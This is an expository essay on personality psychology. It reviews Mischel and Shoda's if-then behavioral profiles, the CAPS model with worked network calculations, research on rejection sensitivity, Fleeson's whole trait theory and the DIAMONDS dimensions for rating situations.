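A mean above zero is also consistent with one kind of trait explanation. Mischel and Shoda's test assumes that a broad trait shifts behavior by the same number of standard deviations in every situation, but a trait might have a strong effect after teasing and a weak one after praise. Suppose a child's expected score is their trait level multiplied by .8 after teasing and by .2 after praise. A child two standard deviations above average on the trait would have expected scores of 1.6 and 0.4 in both samples, and a child two standard deviations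 below average would have expected scores of −1.6 and −0.4. Both children would have stable profiles, even though a single number, the trait level, describes each child.

If this explanation is right and the trait raises aggression in every situation, no child should be reliably far above average in one situation and below average in another. Child 9 was, and child 28's profile had a different shape. Mischel writes that a child may be among the least aggressive when peers tease but well known for responding angrily to praise. But researchers choose their illustrations, and two children can't show how often such reversals occur. The mean of .47 probably reflects both real differences in what provokes children and some effect of a trait that matters more in certain situations.

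The sample was also unusual, because these children were in treatment partly for the behavior being recorded and may have reacted more strongly to particular situations than most children do. The camp's routine repeatedly exposed them to the same few provocations, which is ideal for measuring a profile but unlike much of ordinary life. Six weeks is also a short time in a child's development. An observer who has watched a boy for a month may come to expect an outburst whenever a counselor warns him. Mischel reports high reliability among well-trained observers, so careless recording is unlikely, but they could all have shared an expectation that biased what they recorded.

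Even for verbal aggression, a profile stability of .47 means that roughly half of the variation in shape within one sample did not carry over to the next. A profile's elevation, or the person's overall level of the behavior, also matters. Mischel accepts that people differ stably in their overall levels of almost any behavior, and a camp director who wants to know which children will need the most supervision may do well to look at those levels first.

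### Students who called themselves consistent

In 1974, the psychologists Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed that some traits don't apply to some people. If so, people who say in advance that they are consistent on a trait should show high consistency across situations. Bem and Allen's first results were encouraging. Mischel and his colleague Philip Peake tested the idea more thoroughly at Carleton, a small American college, and published the results in 1982.

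They observed the conscientiousness of 63 students repeatedly during a semester, in settings that included the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Other undergraduates had supplied the behaviors and settings they considered relevant. Students who saw themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than students who saw themselves as variable, but they were more stable over time within the same type of situation. According to Mischel and Shoda, Bem and Allen's own data contained the same pattern.

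For their 1995 paper, Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the Carleton data to calculate profile stability. It was close to .5 among the students who saw themselves as consistent, and trivial among the others. Mischel and Shoda conclude that the intuition of consistency is neither paradoxical nor an illusion. In their view, people who see themselves as consistently conscientious are noticing that they do the same thing whenever the same kind of situation recurs.

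The interpretation is plausible, but the reanalysis adds less evidence than it appears to. In the notation above, the 1982 results gave the students who described themselves as consistent a higher $p + i$ than the others and about the same $p$. They therefore had a higher $i$ and less noise, and so a higher profile stability. The 1995 figure largely restates what Mischel and Peake had already found in the same 63 people.

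On average, the students who saw themselves as inconsistent had almost no stable profile across the situations the researchers had chosen. They may have had no lasting pattern of conscientiousness, or the situations, which other undergraduates had nominated, may have lacked the features that mattered to them. Mischel and Shoda warn about this second problem, which arises when researchers choose situations that mean little to the people they study. The Carleton data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

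It would also be a mistake to divide people into consistent and inconsistent types on this evidence. Diener and Larsen did find some generality, since the students whose feelings were steadiest between one pair of situations were usually among the steadier ones between other pairs too. But consistency on one trait seems to say little about consistency on another. Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues (2021), in *Distinguishing simple and residual consistencies in functionally equivalent and non-equivalent situations*, gave each participant a consistency score for each trait,

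$$I = 1 - \frac{(z_A - z_{A'})^2}{2}$$

where $z_A$ and $z_{A'}$ are the participant's standardized scores in two situations. Someone who keeps exactly the same standing gets a 1, and the average over everyone is almost the same as the ordinary correlation. In the first of their four studies, the scores for different traits had an average correlation of only .10. Knowing that someone is steadily assertive was little help in predicting whether the same person would be steadily orderly.

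### What other people notice

If the shape of a profile is a real feature of a person, other people might respond to it. Mischel reports that the campers' profiles matched observers' impressions of them. So two children with the same overall level of aggression could seem like different kinds of people, depending on whom they were aggressive toward and when.

Experiments on how people judge personality are also consistent with stable if-then profiles. Participants associated five common trait words, including "friendly" and "shy", with characteristic if-then patterns. On this view, the everyday meaning of "shy" includes a condition, since people expect a shy person to behave differently among strangers than among old friends. When participants learned about someone's stable if-then pattern, they used it to infer the person's motives, and then inferred traits from those motives. However, these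 experiments concern how people think about profiles, so they can't establish how many people have them.

*Behavioral signatures at the ballpark* (2009) addressed both questions outside a treatment program. Researchers unobtrusively recorded how youth baseball coaches behaved while their teams were winning, losing, or in a tied or close half-inning. Most coaches had stable and individually distinctive patterns of support and instruction across these situations. The researchers also asked the players how they felt about their coaches.

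How often a coach was supportive, punitive or instructive overall accounted for little of the difference in how much players liked the coach. How supportive a coach was while winning and how punitive while losing were better predictors. Punitive behavior while winning and supportive behavior while losing were not significantly related to liking.

This evidence is useful because observers recorded the coaches' behavior and players supplied the opinions, so no one person was the source of both. The study also found stable patterns using situations defined only by the score, an objective cue that anyone can read. An outward label like this can work well when nearly everyone present cares about what it stands for. The weakness is again the small number of situations, since a coach's profile over winning, losing and close play has only three points.

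### Profiles in people's own reports

Watching people for 167 hours each takes a lot of time, so most later researchers have asked people to report on themselves. Vansteelandt and Van Mechelen (1998), in *Individual Differences in Situation-Behavior Profiles*, studied hostile behavior in frustrating situations. They simultaneously sorted situations, behaviors and people into classes, and described each type of person by a set of rules of the form "if a situation of this class occurs, then a behavior of that class follows". The advantage is that many people can share a profile, whereas the camp method treats each child's as unique. Mischel cites this work among the early signs that stable profiles are the rule. But a typology mainly describes how people differ at the time they answer, and researchers need a second set of answers from the same people to learn whether they stay in the same type.

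A diary study provided more direct evidence on stability. For 20 days, participants recorded their social interactions soon after they occurred, including whether they had been dominant, submissive, agreeable or quarrelsome. The researchers defined four situations by whether the other person had seemed agreeable or quarrelsome, and dominant or submissive. After removing the average effect of each situation, they found stable differences between people in their overall levels of each behavior and in how their behavior varied with the other person's.

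In the diary method, the "if" includes the participant's construal, because a partner counted as quarrelsome when the participant thought so. This fits Mischel and Shoda's theory better than an observer's code does. But the same person reports both the situation and the response. Someone who has just been sharp with a colleague may remember the colleague as quarrelsome, and if they do this habitually, their diary will show a stable if-then pattern that comes partly from self-justification.

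More recent studies often replace the list of situations with a scale. If a person rates many moments for how much duty they involve and for how conscientious the person is being, a researcher can fit

$$\text{state} = a + b \times \text{situation rating} + \text{noise}$$

for each person. The intercept $a$ is the person's expected state when the situation rating is zero (usually set at that person's average), and the slope $b$ is how much the state changes as the rating goes up. A slope is an if-then profile with a graded "if". One person might become far more conscientious as duty increases, while another hardly changes.

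Five studies with 952 participants and 32,052 reports from daily life estimated such slopes, relating eight perceived qualities of situations to momentary levels of five broad traits. People differed substantially in their slopes. The average reliability was .47, so slightly more than half of the variation in the estimated slopes was measurement noise. Over a short interval, the correlation between earlier and later slopes averaged .43 after correcting for unreliable measurement, which is modest for a supposedly lasting part of personality. Either people's reactions really change within a short time, or the slopes depend on which situations occurred during the period.

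The slopes were only weakly and inconsistently related to people's average states, trait questionnaire scores and happiness. This arguably favors Mischel and Shoda's view, since slopes that merely repeated broad traits would be redundant. But it also means that these studies found little that the slopes predict. In the baseball study, by contrast, specific combinations of situation and behavior were related to how players felt about a coach.

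### Taking the broad trait out first

Horstmann and colleagues asked how much consistency would remain after controlling for people's scores on the relevant trait questionnaire. Someone who is first on the dance floor at two conference dinners may just be an extravert. If extraversion scores don't fully explain the dancing at both dinners, the person may have a more specific habit of dancing at conference dinners.

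In their first study, 158 people rated their own traits on 100 statements. Three weeks later, they imagined a private party where they knew only one person, described in about 250 words, and rated how the same statements would apply to them there. After another three weeks, they rated a reworded version of the party. The second study followed the same plan with 115 people and two dissimilar situations. The other two studies used reports from daily life, by 196 people in Germany and 202 in the United States, and the researchers used participants' ratings of their situations to pick out similar and dissimilar ones.

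They called the ordinary correlation between people's behavior in two situations simple consistency. To calculate residual consistency, they used trait scores to predict behavior in each situation and then correlated the prediction errors between the two situations.

| | Similar situations, simple | Similar situations, residual | Dissimilar situations, simple | Dissimilar situations, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
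| Imagined situations | .86 | .59 | .68 | .35 |
| Daily life, Germany | .67 | .65 | .35 | .33 |
| Daily life, United States | .73 | .71 | .45 | .42 |

In every row, consistency was higher in similar situations than in dissimilar ones, even after the researchers removed the effect of trait scores. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that people respond to equivalent situations in consistent ways that their trait scores do not explain.

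The size of the residual figures needs care. If the trait score has the same correlation $t$ with behavior in both situations, and $r$ is the simple consistency, then

$$\text{residual consistency} = \frac{r - t^2}{1 - t^2}$$

For the imagined parties, $t$ was .81, and the formula reduces .86 to .59. In the American daily-life data, $t$ was only between .21 and .24, so removing the trait scores could change little. The residual .71 is high partly because the questionnaire poorly predicted what people were like at a given moment. Whatever it missed, including some of their general level of the behavior, stayed in the residual.

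The daily-life rows have a further problem, because the situations came from each participant's own week. One person's similar situations might have been evenings with friends, and another's might have been hours of study. Most people are more sociable with friends than when studying, so the first person would report more sociability than the second on both occasions, even if the two would react identically to the same events. The correlation would then reflect the situations people encountered as well as how they individually react.

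The imagined parties avoid this difficulty because everyone read the same descriptions. But people who had already described themselves on 100 statements may have relied on that self-description instead of imagining the party. Simple consistency across dissimilar imagined situations was .68, several times higher than the .14 that Newcomb found in daily records of boys' behavior, so imagining situations seems to make people look more consistent than they are.

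### Does self-report create the patterns?

In the summary of *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a German Research Foundation (DFG) project that began in 2024, the psychologist Niclas Kuper objects that previous work on these links has relied almost exclusively on one method at a time, often self-report. If the same person rates both the situation and the reaction on the same screen, what looks like an if-then profile could reflect how that person tends to answer questions.

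One such habit is using the whole range of a scale where others stay near the middle. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* (2025) tested whether this habit explains why some people's ratings vary more than others'. For a week, 399 participants rated their feelings and personality up to five times a day and also repeatedly rated features of images. If variability came from a style of answering, people whose ratings of themselves varied a lot should also have varied a lot in their ratings of the images. Only 1 of the 10 correlations was significant, which makes a general answering style an unlikely explanation for variability. The study doesn't show whether answering style explains if-then profiles, because it measured how much people vary overall, and a profile concerns which situations bring out a behavior.

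Some researchers have controlled the situations instead. In two online studies, 622 and 818 people responded to a standard set of 62 pictures or 62 videos filmed from a first-person perspective. Everyone saw the same material, so differences in which situations people encountered could not produce the results. Person-by-situation interactions were still large, and people again differed considerably in how their states changed with the situation's qualities. The effect of a trait also varied between situations, as in the alternative explanation of the camp data, but these differences were smaller. The responses were self-reports about scenes on a screen, and large interactions in one session don't show that a profile lasts.

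The categories may also be too coarse. The camp researchers combined all peers into one category and all adults into another, although a child might obey one counselor's warnings and defy another's. *Considering the 'with whom'* (2024) found that specific partners and social roles explained up to 20.5 percent of the variance in the quality of people's social interactions. The study measured the quality of interactions rather than behavior, but the result gives some reason to think that for many people the "if" includes a particular person. If so, a profile over broad categories will look less stable whenever the mix of partners changes between samples.

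Overall differences between people remain in all of this later work. Zuroff and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond trait models of self-criticism and self-compassion*, aimed to separate average levels from if-then patterns within the self. They measured self-criticism, self-reassurance and self-compassion in eight areas of people's view of themselves, rather than in outside situations. In four samples of young adults, differences between people accounted for at least 29 percent of the variance in each measure. People who are harsh about their own failings in one area of life therefore tend to be harsh about them in others.

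However, elevation and shape seem fairly separate. In the online studies with pictures and videos, interactions between people's broad trait scores and the measured qualities of situations were very small, although the person-by-situation interactions as a whole were large. A trait questionnaire can therefore give a fair idea of how sociable someone is on average, but it is a poor guide to which situations make that person more or less sociable.

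## How can one stable system produce changing behavior?

A thermostat can keep the same setting all winter while the heating goes on and off many times a day. Mischel and Shoda explain if-then profiles in a similar way. In their cognitive-affective processing system (CAPS) theory, each person has a stable system of thoughts and feelings, and different features of situations activate different parts of it. Behavior then changes from one situation to another even if the system stays the same.

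Mischel argues that we should expect this kind of variation from anyone who copes well with life. If two situations mean different things to a person, there is no theoretical reason to expect the same behavior in both, and noticing small differences between them is often useful. For example, a teenager who teases his best friend will probably regret teasing a new teacher the same way.

### Five kinds of unit

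CAPS has five kinds of unit. The table's right-hand column applies them to Mischel and Shoda's example of a patient waiting for medical test results. Their example doesn't mention a goal, so the one in the table is an addition.

| Kind of unit | What it includes | In the waiting patient |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings | Categories for oneself, other people, events and situations | "This is a threat to my health" |
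| Expectancies and beliefs | Beliefs about the social world, about what an action will lead to, and about one's own abilities | "I can't control this"; "the news will be bad" |
| Affects | Feelings, emotions and bodily reactions | Anxiety |
| Goals and values | Outcomes a person wants or wants to avoid, and longer projects | Staying healthy |
| Competencies and self-regulatory plans | Things a person is able to do, and strategies for managing actions and feelings | Defensive plans |

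The episode begins when the patient picks out certain features of the situation. These activate the thought of a health threat and trigger anxiety. The anxiety makes the patient look for more signs of danger, which reactivates the thought. The thought also activates the belief that the situation is uncontrollable, which brings more anxiety and an expectation of bad news. Together, the anxiety and the expectation activate defensive plans, and the patient starts to act on several of them to varying degrees. All this happens more or less at once, so the order described here is partly a convenience.

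Every step depends on a link between two units. Activity in one unit raises activity in the other if the link is excitatory and lowers it if the link is inhibitory. In a second patient, the thought of a health threat might activate the belief "I got through this last time", which inhibits anxiety. This patient may end up reading a magazine, despite sitting in the same waiting room and being capable of all the same thoughts.

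Many earlier theories held that people differ in how easily particular thoughts and feelings come to mind. Mischel and Shoda accept this and add that people also differ in how their thoughts and feelings are linked. The links describe which thoughts and feelings affect which others. Mischel and Shoda do not claim that each thought or feeling has its own place in the brain.

They also distinguish the structure of the system from its state. The structure consists of the units and links, and it stays much the same unless the person learns something new, develops, or changes biochemically. The state is the pattern of activation at a given moment. It changes whenever the person notices different features, interprets them differently, or merely starts brooding about something.

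Experiments with four-year-olds show how much an encoding can matter when the outward situation stays the same. Children waiting to get pretzels found it extremely hard to keep waiting if the researchers had led them to think about the crunchy, salty taste. Those led to think of the pretzels as little logs found waiting easy. These results are good evidence that encodings influence behavior, though they don't show that people have stable networks of their own.

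### Two irritable people, calculated by hand

A very small network can model Mischel and Shoda's two irritable people, the woman who dislikes being ignored and the man who dislikes hearing personal stories. The weights below are invented. A positive weight means an excitatory link, a negative weight means an inhibitory link, and zero means no link.

| Link | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues leave me alone → "they are ignoring me" | +1 | 0 |
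| Colleagues tell me personal stories → "they are ignoring me" | −1 | 0 |
| Colleagues leave me alone → "they are intruding" | 0 | −1 |
| Colleagues tell me personal stories → "they are intruding" | 0 | +1 |
| "They are ignoring me" → irritation | +1 | +1 |
| "They are intruding" → irritation | +1 | +1 |

Suppose that in a quiet office the first feature (being left alone) has a strength of .8 and the second (personal stories) a strength of .2, and that in a chatty office these values are reversed. To find how active a unit is, multiply each input by its weight and add the results, counting any negative total as zero. In the quiet office, the woman's thought that people are ignoring her has an activation of

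$$(1 \times .8) + (-1 \times .2) = .6$$

and her irritation is therefore also .6. In the chatty office the sum is .2 − .8 = −.6, which counts as zero, so she isn't irritated at all. The man's sums are the reverse.

| | Quiet office | Chatty office | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's irritation | .6 | 0 | .3 |
| Man's irritation | 0 | .6 | .3 |

The weights are the structure, and they stay the same when the woman walks from one office to the other; only her state changes. Irritation works the same way in both people because the last two rows of their weights match. They differ only in how they interpret silence and stories.

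A change in the structure would change the profile. If the woman comes to believe that quiet colleagues are usually busy, the first weight might fall from 1 to .5. Her irritation in the quiet office would then be .4 − .2 = .2, and her average would drop from .3 to .1. Mischel and Shoda think of successful therapy as this kind of change. A client who only avoids quiet offices keeps the old link, which can become active again in another place that feels the same, or while the client is alone and ruminating.

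### One hundred simulated people

To check that such a network can produce stable profiles, Mischel and Shoda programmed a computer simulation of 100 hypothetical individuals in 15 situations. Each situation contained one of the 15 possible pairs of six features. Each individual had four units that responded to the features and a fifth for a behavior the researchers labeled "friendly."

An individual had 28 weights, 24 from the six features to the four units and four from those units to the behavior. The program drew each weight at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of .5, and then kept it fixed. A unit switched on if its weighted inputs added up to more than zero, and otherwise stayed off. In symbols,

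$$a_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i w_{ij} f_i > 0, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{behavior} = \sum_j v_j a_j + \text{noise}$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to unit $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight from unit $j$ to the behavior. The noise had a standard deviation of .3 and stood for everything unsystematic that affects what a person does.

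The article's appendix lists the weights of one individual, Person 1, so readers can repeat the calculation. Person 1's weights from the four units to friendly behavior are .20, −.56, 1.07 and .55. When features 3 and 4 are present, unit 1 receives .31 from feature 3 and −.05 from feature 4, for a total of .26, so it switches on. The results for three of the 15 situations, before noise is added, are as follows.

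| Features present | Input to unit 1 | Input to unit 2 | Input to unit 3 | Input to unit 4 | Friendly behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | .26 (on) | −.48 (off) | .97 (on) | 1.40 (on) | .20 + 1.07 + .55 = 1.82 |
| 4 and 5 | −.47 (off) | 1.18 (on) | .87 (on) | 1.04 (on) | −.56 + 1.07 + .55 = 1.06 |
| 1 and 5 | −.71 (off) | 1.34 (on) | −.46 (off) | .09 (on) | −.56 + .55 = −.01 |

Person 1 is therefore very friendly in one situation and indifferent in another, with the same 28 weights throughout.

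Mischel and Shoda ran every individual through the 15 situations twice, with new noise each time, and correlated the two profiles. This correlation, the measure of profile stability, averaged .66 and was above .20 for 90 of the 100 individuals. Because the weights averaged zero, no situation made the group as a whole much friendlier than another, so the stable profile shapes reflected differences between individuals.

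The .66 is not a prediction about real people, because its size depends on the amount of noise the researchers chose. With $V$ for the variance of an individual's expected behavior across the situations and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the noise, the earlier formula for profile stability becomes

$$\text{profile stability} \approx \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2}$$

For Person 1, calculating $V$ over all 15 situations gives .435. With $\sigma$ at .3, the expected stability is .435/(.435 + .09), or .83, which matches the value Mischel and Shoda report. Doubling the noise to .6 would reduce it to .55, and noise of .7 would reduce it to .47, the figure for verbal aggression at the summer camp. Adjusting the noise could produce almost any positive value, as Mischel and Shoda acknowledge when they say that the size of the coefficients depends on the noise but their sign does not.

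The formula also explains why some individuals have low profile stability. If someone's weights make them about equally friendly everywhere, $V$ is small and noise dominates the profile. One of the six individuals whose profiles the article prints had a stability of only .13, although that individual's structure was as fixed as anyone else's. Low profile stability therefore doesn't show that a person's underlying system is unstable.

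The simulated people also differed in their average friendliness, although no unit represented a general tendency to be friendly. An individual's average is the sum of the four output weights, each multiplied by the share of situations in which its unit is on. Person 1's units are on in 4, 7, 9 and 14 of the 15 situations, so the average is

$$\frac{4(.20) + 7(-.56) + 9(1.07) + 14(.55)}{15} \approx .95$$

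Someone whose most active units happened to have negative output weights would have a negative average. Mischel and Shoda conclude that their system can produce stable differences in overall level without any unit corresponding to a trait.

The conclusion is correct, but Person 1's unit 4 is on in all but one of the situations and adds .55 to friendliness each time, so in practice it works much like a broad trait. The simulation shows that researchers can explain differences in averages without assuming broad dispositions, but it doesn't show whether real people have units that are nearly always on.

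The program was also much simpler than the theory. Its four units had no links to one another, so nothing in it resembled the patient's loop between anxiety and the thought of a threat. Behavior could not change the next situation either, whereas in life an angry remark can make a friendly colleague unfriendly.

### Rejection sensitivity

The best-developed application of the theory is to rejection sensitivity, a disposition to anxiously expect rejection, readily perceive it and overreact to it. In *Implications of Rejection Sensitivity for Intimate Relationships*, Downey and Feldman (1996) trace this disposition to childhood rejection, which teaches some people to expect refusal when they ask for support and to care a great deal about avoiding it.

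Their questionnaire describes 18 requests, such as asking a friend for a big favor or asking one's parents to come to an important occasion. For each request, people rate from 1 to 6 how anxious they would be about the answer and how likely the other person would be to agree. The score combines the two ratings:

$$\text{rejection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{s=1}^{18} \text{anxiety}_s \times (7 - \text{expected acceptance}_s)$$

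Someone who rates a request 5 for anxiety and 2 for expected acceptance gets 5 × 5 = 25 for that item. An equally anxious person who feels almost sure of acceptance, rating it 6, gets only 5 × 1 = 5. Downey and Feldman multiplied the ratings because they had found in interviews that people who are anxious about rejection don't always expect it, and they were interested in people who do both. In CAPS terms, the questionnaire measures an affect and an expectancy in situations likely to activate them.

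Among 584 students, the average score was 9.66, with a standard deviation of 3.03. Scores correlated .83 with scores two or three weeks later and .78 with scores after four months. A single factor accounted for 27 percent of the variance in the items. This justifies an overall score but suggests that answers also depend on whom the person is asking and for what.

Downey and Feldman brought 47 of these students into the laboratory to test whether sensitive people perceive rejection more readily. Each student had a pleasant ten-minute conversation with a stranger of the opposite sex who was secretly working with the researchers. The students expected a second conversation, but the experimenter told some of them that the other person did not want to continue, without giving a reason, and told the rest that there wasn't enough time. The second conversation was canceled in both groups, so the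 groups differed only in whether the student could take this as a rejection.

Students rated their mood before the conversation and after the announcement. When the reason was lack of time, feelings of rejection fell slightly whatever the student's score. When the stranger had apparently chosen to leave, students with higher scores felt more rejected. The coefficient for this difference between the groups was .06 per questionnaire point (t(43) = 2.46, p < .02). Students one standard deviation apart in sensitivity would differ by about .2 on a mood scale from 0 to 3, a modest effect. The corresponding coefficients for anxiety, anger and depression were .02 or less, and none was significant.

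The experimenter, who didn't know the students' scores, also noted how they reacted to the news. Among those who heard that the stranger did not want to continue, more sensitive students tended to react more negatively (r = .52). One sensitive student later wondered what she or he had done wrong, while a less sensitive one thought the stranger was in a rush. The estimates are rough because there were only 47 students, but the pattern is what one would expect from CAPS, since the disposition made a difference only when the relevant feature was present.

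Mischel and Shoda suggest that rejection sensitivity can make the same man both cruel and tender. When his partner pays attention to someone else, he may think "she doesn't love me", expect her to leave, and become angry and controlling. With a new partner who has not yet committed, or a current partner who is about to leave, he may be more romantic and caring than most men. On this account it is pointless to ask which is the real man, because both kinds of behavior come from one system. They may also serve one goal, but Mischel and Shoda leave that as a question for research.

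The evidence that rejection-sensitive people react with hostility is fairly good, although the laboratory experiment showed hurt instead, and the experimenter rated no student as angry. In a further study, of dating couples, Downey and Feldman found that sensitive men's jealousy and sensitive women's hostility and reduced support helped explain their partners' dissatisfaction. *Interrelations of Justice, Rejection, Provocation, and Moral Disgust Sensitivity* (2016) cites an experiment in which the link between rejection in a computer game and aggression depended on how rejection-sensitive the players were.

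Much less evidence supports the tender side. The closest comes from research on everyday social interactions, described in PsyPost's *New study provides insight into how sensitivity to rejection shapes daily social interactions*. Compared with other people, rejection-sensitive people enjoyed interactions more with those they were close to and less with those they were distant from. The two differences appeared to cancel out, so their interactions were no less pleasant overall. An average would hide this profile, but enjoying a friend's company is not the same as being exceptionally tender toward a partner who might leave.

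Rejection-sensitive people don't become warmer toward everyone whose acceptance is uncertain. *Effects of rejection intensity and rejection sensitivity on social approach behavior* (Schaan, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 121 women were included or rejected, then worked with a stranger on a task that involved touch. The more rejection-sensitive women sought less physical contact. This result narrows the range of situations in which Mischel and Shoda's claim could be true, but it doesn't contradict the claim, because a stranger in a laboratory is not a potential partner.

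Rejection sensitivity also shows how people's interpretations, by shaping their behavior, can change the situations they meet. A man who reacts to imagined rejection with threats makes real rejection more likely. *Social exclusion increases interpersonal distance through need threat* (2026) describes the same process as a self-perpetuating cycle, in which hostility and withdrawal reinforce the expectations that led to them. An observer who sees only the later stages may think the man is responding accurately to a cold partner.

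### Is the theory too flexible to test?

Rejection-sensitive people may respond with hostility, withdrawal or tenderness, and one can explain any of these responses afterward by drawing a plausible set of links. This suggests a serious objection, that no behavior could show CAPS as a whole to be wrong.

In the simulation, each individual had 28 adjustable weights for a profile of 15 points. With 15 mediating units instead of four, one could give each situation its own unit, active only in that situation, and set the output weights to reproduce any profile exactly. If a profile failed to repeat, a defender of the model could say that the person's internal state had been different on the second occasion. If someone behaved the same way everywhere, the defender could say that the situations didn't differ in any feature that mattered to that person.

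Even a perfect record of behavior would not be enough to identify the network. If the weights leading to "they are ignoring me" were halved for the woman in the quiet office, and the weight from that thought to irritation were doubled, her irritation in every office would stay exactly the same. She would think less readily that people were ignoring her, but mind it more when she did. Mischel and Shoda report getting essentially the same results with different rules for how units add up their inputs and switch on, and with different numbers of units. This makes their demonstration more robust, but it also means that stable profiles don't support one version of the network over another.

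The general theory would be hard to keep believing if people had no stable profiles in any domain, however well researchers chose the situations. But this is a weak test, because a trait whose influence is stronger in some situations than in others would also produce stable profiles.

The best reply is that the theory becomes testable when researchers apply it to a particular area of life. Mischel and Shoda recommend starting with a "domain map", a list of the thoughts, feelings and links likely to matter for the behavior. The map limits which explanations a researcher may use later. Downey and Feldman worked this way. They measured anxiety and expectations with a questionnaire before anyone met the stranger, named the feature that should activate them, and predicted that feelings of rejection would rise in one group only. The hypothesis would have failed if sensitive students had felt just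 as rejected when time ran out.

The reply succeeds for rejection sensitivity, but it gives only limited support to the network behind it. Downey and Feldman's prediction requires that anxious expectations affect how people interpret ambiguous events, and a psychologist could accept that without accepting the rest of CAPS. It seems fairest to treat CAPS as a framework for building specific theories, some of which will be wrong, and to judge it by how many good ones it leads to. The claim about tenderness still lacks a test as direct as the laboratory one.

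### Traits as distributions of behavior

The psychologist William Fleeson developed a different way to reconcile stable personality with changing behavior. In his studies, people carry a small electronic device for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate from 1 to 7 how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable or intellectual they are being at that moment. Each person's ratings for a trait form a distribution, and Fleeson treats the trait as this whole distribution.

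In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), Fleeson reports that the typical person's behavior varies more from moment to moment than people's averages differ from one another. It varies about as much as emotions do. Yet each person's average hardly changes, and people's averages in one week correlate about .9 with their averages in another. Fleeson concludes that both sides of the debate were right, and that researchers should use traits to predict how someone acts over long periods and study reactions to situations to explain how the person acts at a given moment.

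A distribution describes behavior without explaining it. In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) therefore divide a trait into two parts, the distribution and the mechanisms that produce it. They propose that these mechanisms are social-cognitive, which makes them similar to the encodings, expectancies and goals in CAPS. In *Whole trait theory: Does it work for virtue?*, they describe broad traits as robust and highly predictive, but accept that people respond strongly to situations.

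The two theories are largely compatible. A CAPS network exposed to a steady mixture of situations will produce a steady distribution of behavior. In the 1995 simulation, averaging over 15 situations reduces the noise from .3 to .3/√15, or about .08, so Person 1's average would stay close to .95 every time. We would therefore expect the .9 correlation between weekly averages under either theory, as long as people's weeks resemble one another.

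The distribution account and the if-then account differ in what they treat as the basic description of a person. A distribution records how often someone behaves in a certain way but not in which situations. Ann makes sharp remarks mostly to people below her, and Ben makes them mostly to people above him. Both had scores of 2, 4 and 6, but in opposite orders, so their distributions are identical even though their if-then profiles are opposites.

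Suppose that Ann and Ben both get promoted and now spend half their time with subordinates and half with equals. If their scores are rates for equal amounts of contact, their profiles predict that Ann's average will rise from 4 to 5 and Ben's will fall to 3. Someone who knew only their old distributions would have no reason to expect Ann and Ben to differ. Fleeson and Jayawickreme could explain the change by the mechanisms behind the distributions, but to predict it they would need to know how each person responds to subordinates, which an if-then profile records.

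They also disagree about the role of broad traits. Fleeson and Jayawickreme start with the Big Five traits and look for the mechanisms that produce extraverted or conscientious behavior. Mischel and Shoda start with the mechanisms and regard a broad average of behavior as one result, which may or may not be a useful summary.

The best approach probably depends on the behavior. The Illinois students' satisfaction with life hardly depended on whether they were working or relaxing, so a single distribution would lose little information. A distribution of their feelings of sociability that mixed work and recreation might still have been stable from week to week, but it would have poorly predicted how sociable a student would feel during a long vacation.

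## Can situations be measured on common dimensions?

To predict how sociable a student will feel on vacation, a researcher needs a way to measure how a vacation resembles the situations in which the student has already been observed. If-then profiles have the same problem. The camp researchers described children by their reactions to teasing, warnings and praise, while the baseball researchers described coaches by what they did when winning or losing. The two lists have no situation in common, so nobody can compare a camper's profile with a coach's or use either to predict behavior in an office. Researchers could do both if they rated every situation on the same few scales, much as psychologists rate people on the Big Five traits.

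For a long time psychologists had no common scales for measuring situations. Halevy, Kreps and De Dreu (2019), in *Psychological situations illuminate the meaning of human behavior*, quote the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1964 complaint that researchers handled the idea of the situation "in the most happy-go-lucky way". They also quote a 2008 review that still found no agreed definition or classification of situations.

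Experimenters need a shared description too. *Principles of Situation Research* (Rauthmann, Sherman and Funder, 2015) gives the example of Cyberball, a ball-tossing computer game in which researchers control how often the participant receives the ball. Researchers may assume that rarely getting the ball is social exclusion, without checking whether the participant sees it that way. A participant who merely finds the game slow is in a different psychological situation from the one the researchers intended.

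### Eight dimensions from 89 statements

In *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS* (2014), Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues proposed eight dimensions for rating situations. They started from UC Riverside's Riverside Situational Q-Sort, the set of statements that Sherman and colleagues' students had sorted to describe what they were doing the day before. It includes statements that the situation is potentially enjoyable, that someone is counting on the person to do something, and that someone is criticizing the person.

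By then the Q-Sort had 89 statements, too many for most purposes, and many of them overlapped. Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues therefore applied factor analysis, a method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together, to ratings from several countries. If situations that score high on stress also tend to score high on frustration and tension, one dimension can stand in for all three. The analysis produced eight dimensions, whose initials spell DIAMONDS, except that the "O" is the second letter of "positivity".

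| Dimension | Guiding question | A statement from the 24-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Does something need to be done? | "Task-oriented thinking is required." |
| Intellect | Is deep information processing required? | "The situation contains intellectual stimuli." |
| Adversity | Is someone being overtly threatened? | "I am being criticized." |
| Mating | Is the situation sexually or romantically charged? | "Physical attractiveness is relevant." |
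| pOsitivity | Is the situation pleasant? | "The situation is playful." |
| Negativity | Do negative things taint the situation? | "The situation could elicit stress." |
| Deception | Is someone deceptive? | "It is possible to deceive someone." |
| Sociality | Is social interaction possible, desired or necessary? | "Others show many communicative signals." |

Rauthmann and colleagues give three reasons for choosing these dimensions: different raters substantially agreed on them, the ratings were related to cues (the objective elements of a situation), and the ratings predicted a wide range of behaviors. If raters disagreed on a scale and their ratings were unrelated to cues, the scale would describe the raters more than the situations. A scale that predicted few behaviors would be of little use in if-then research.

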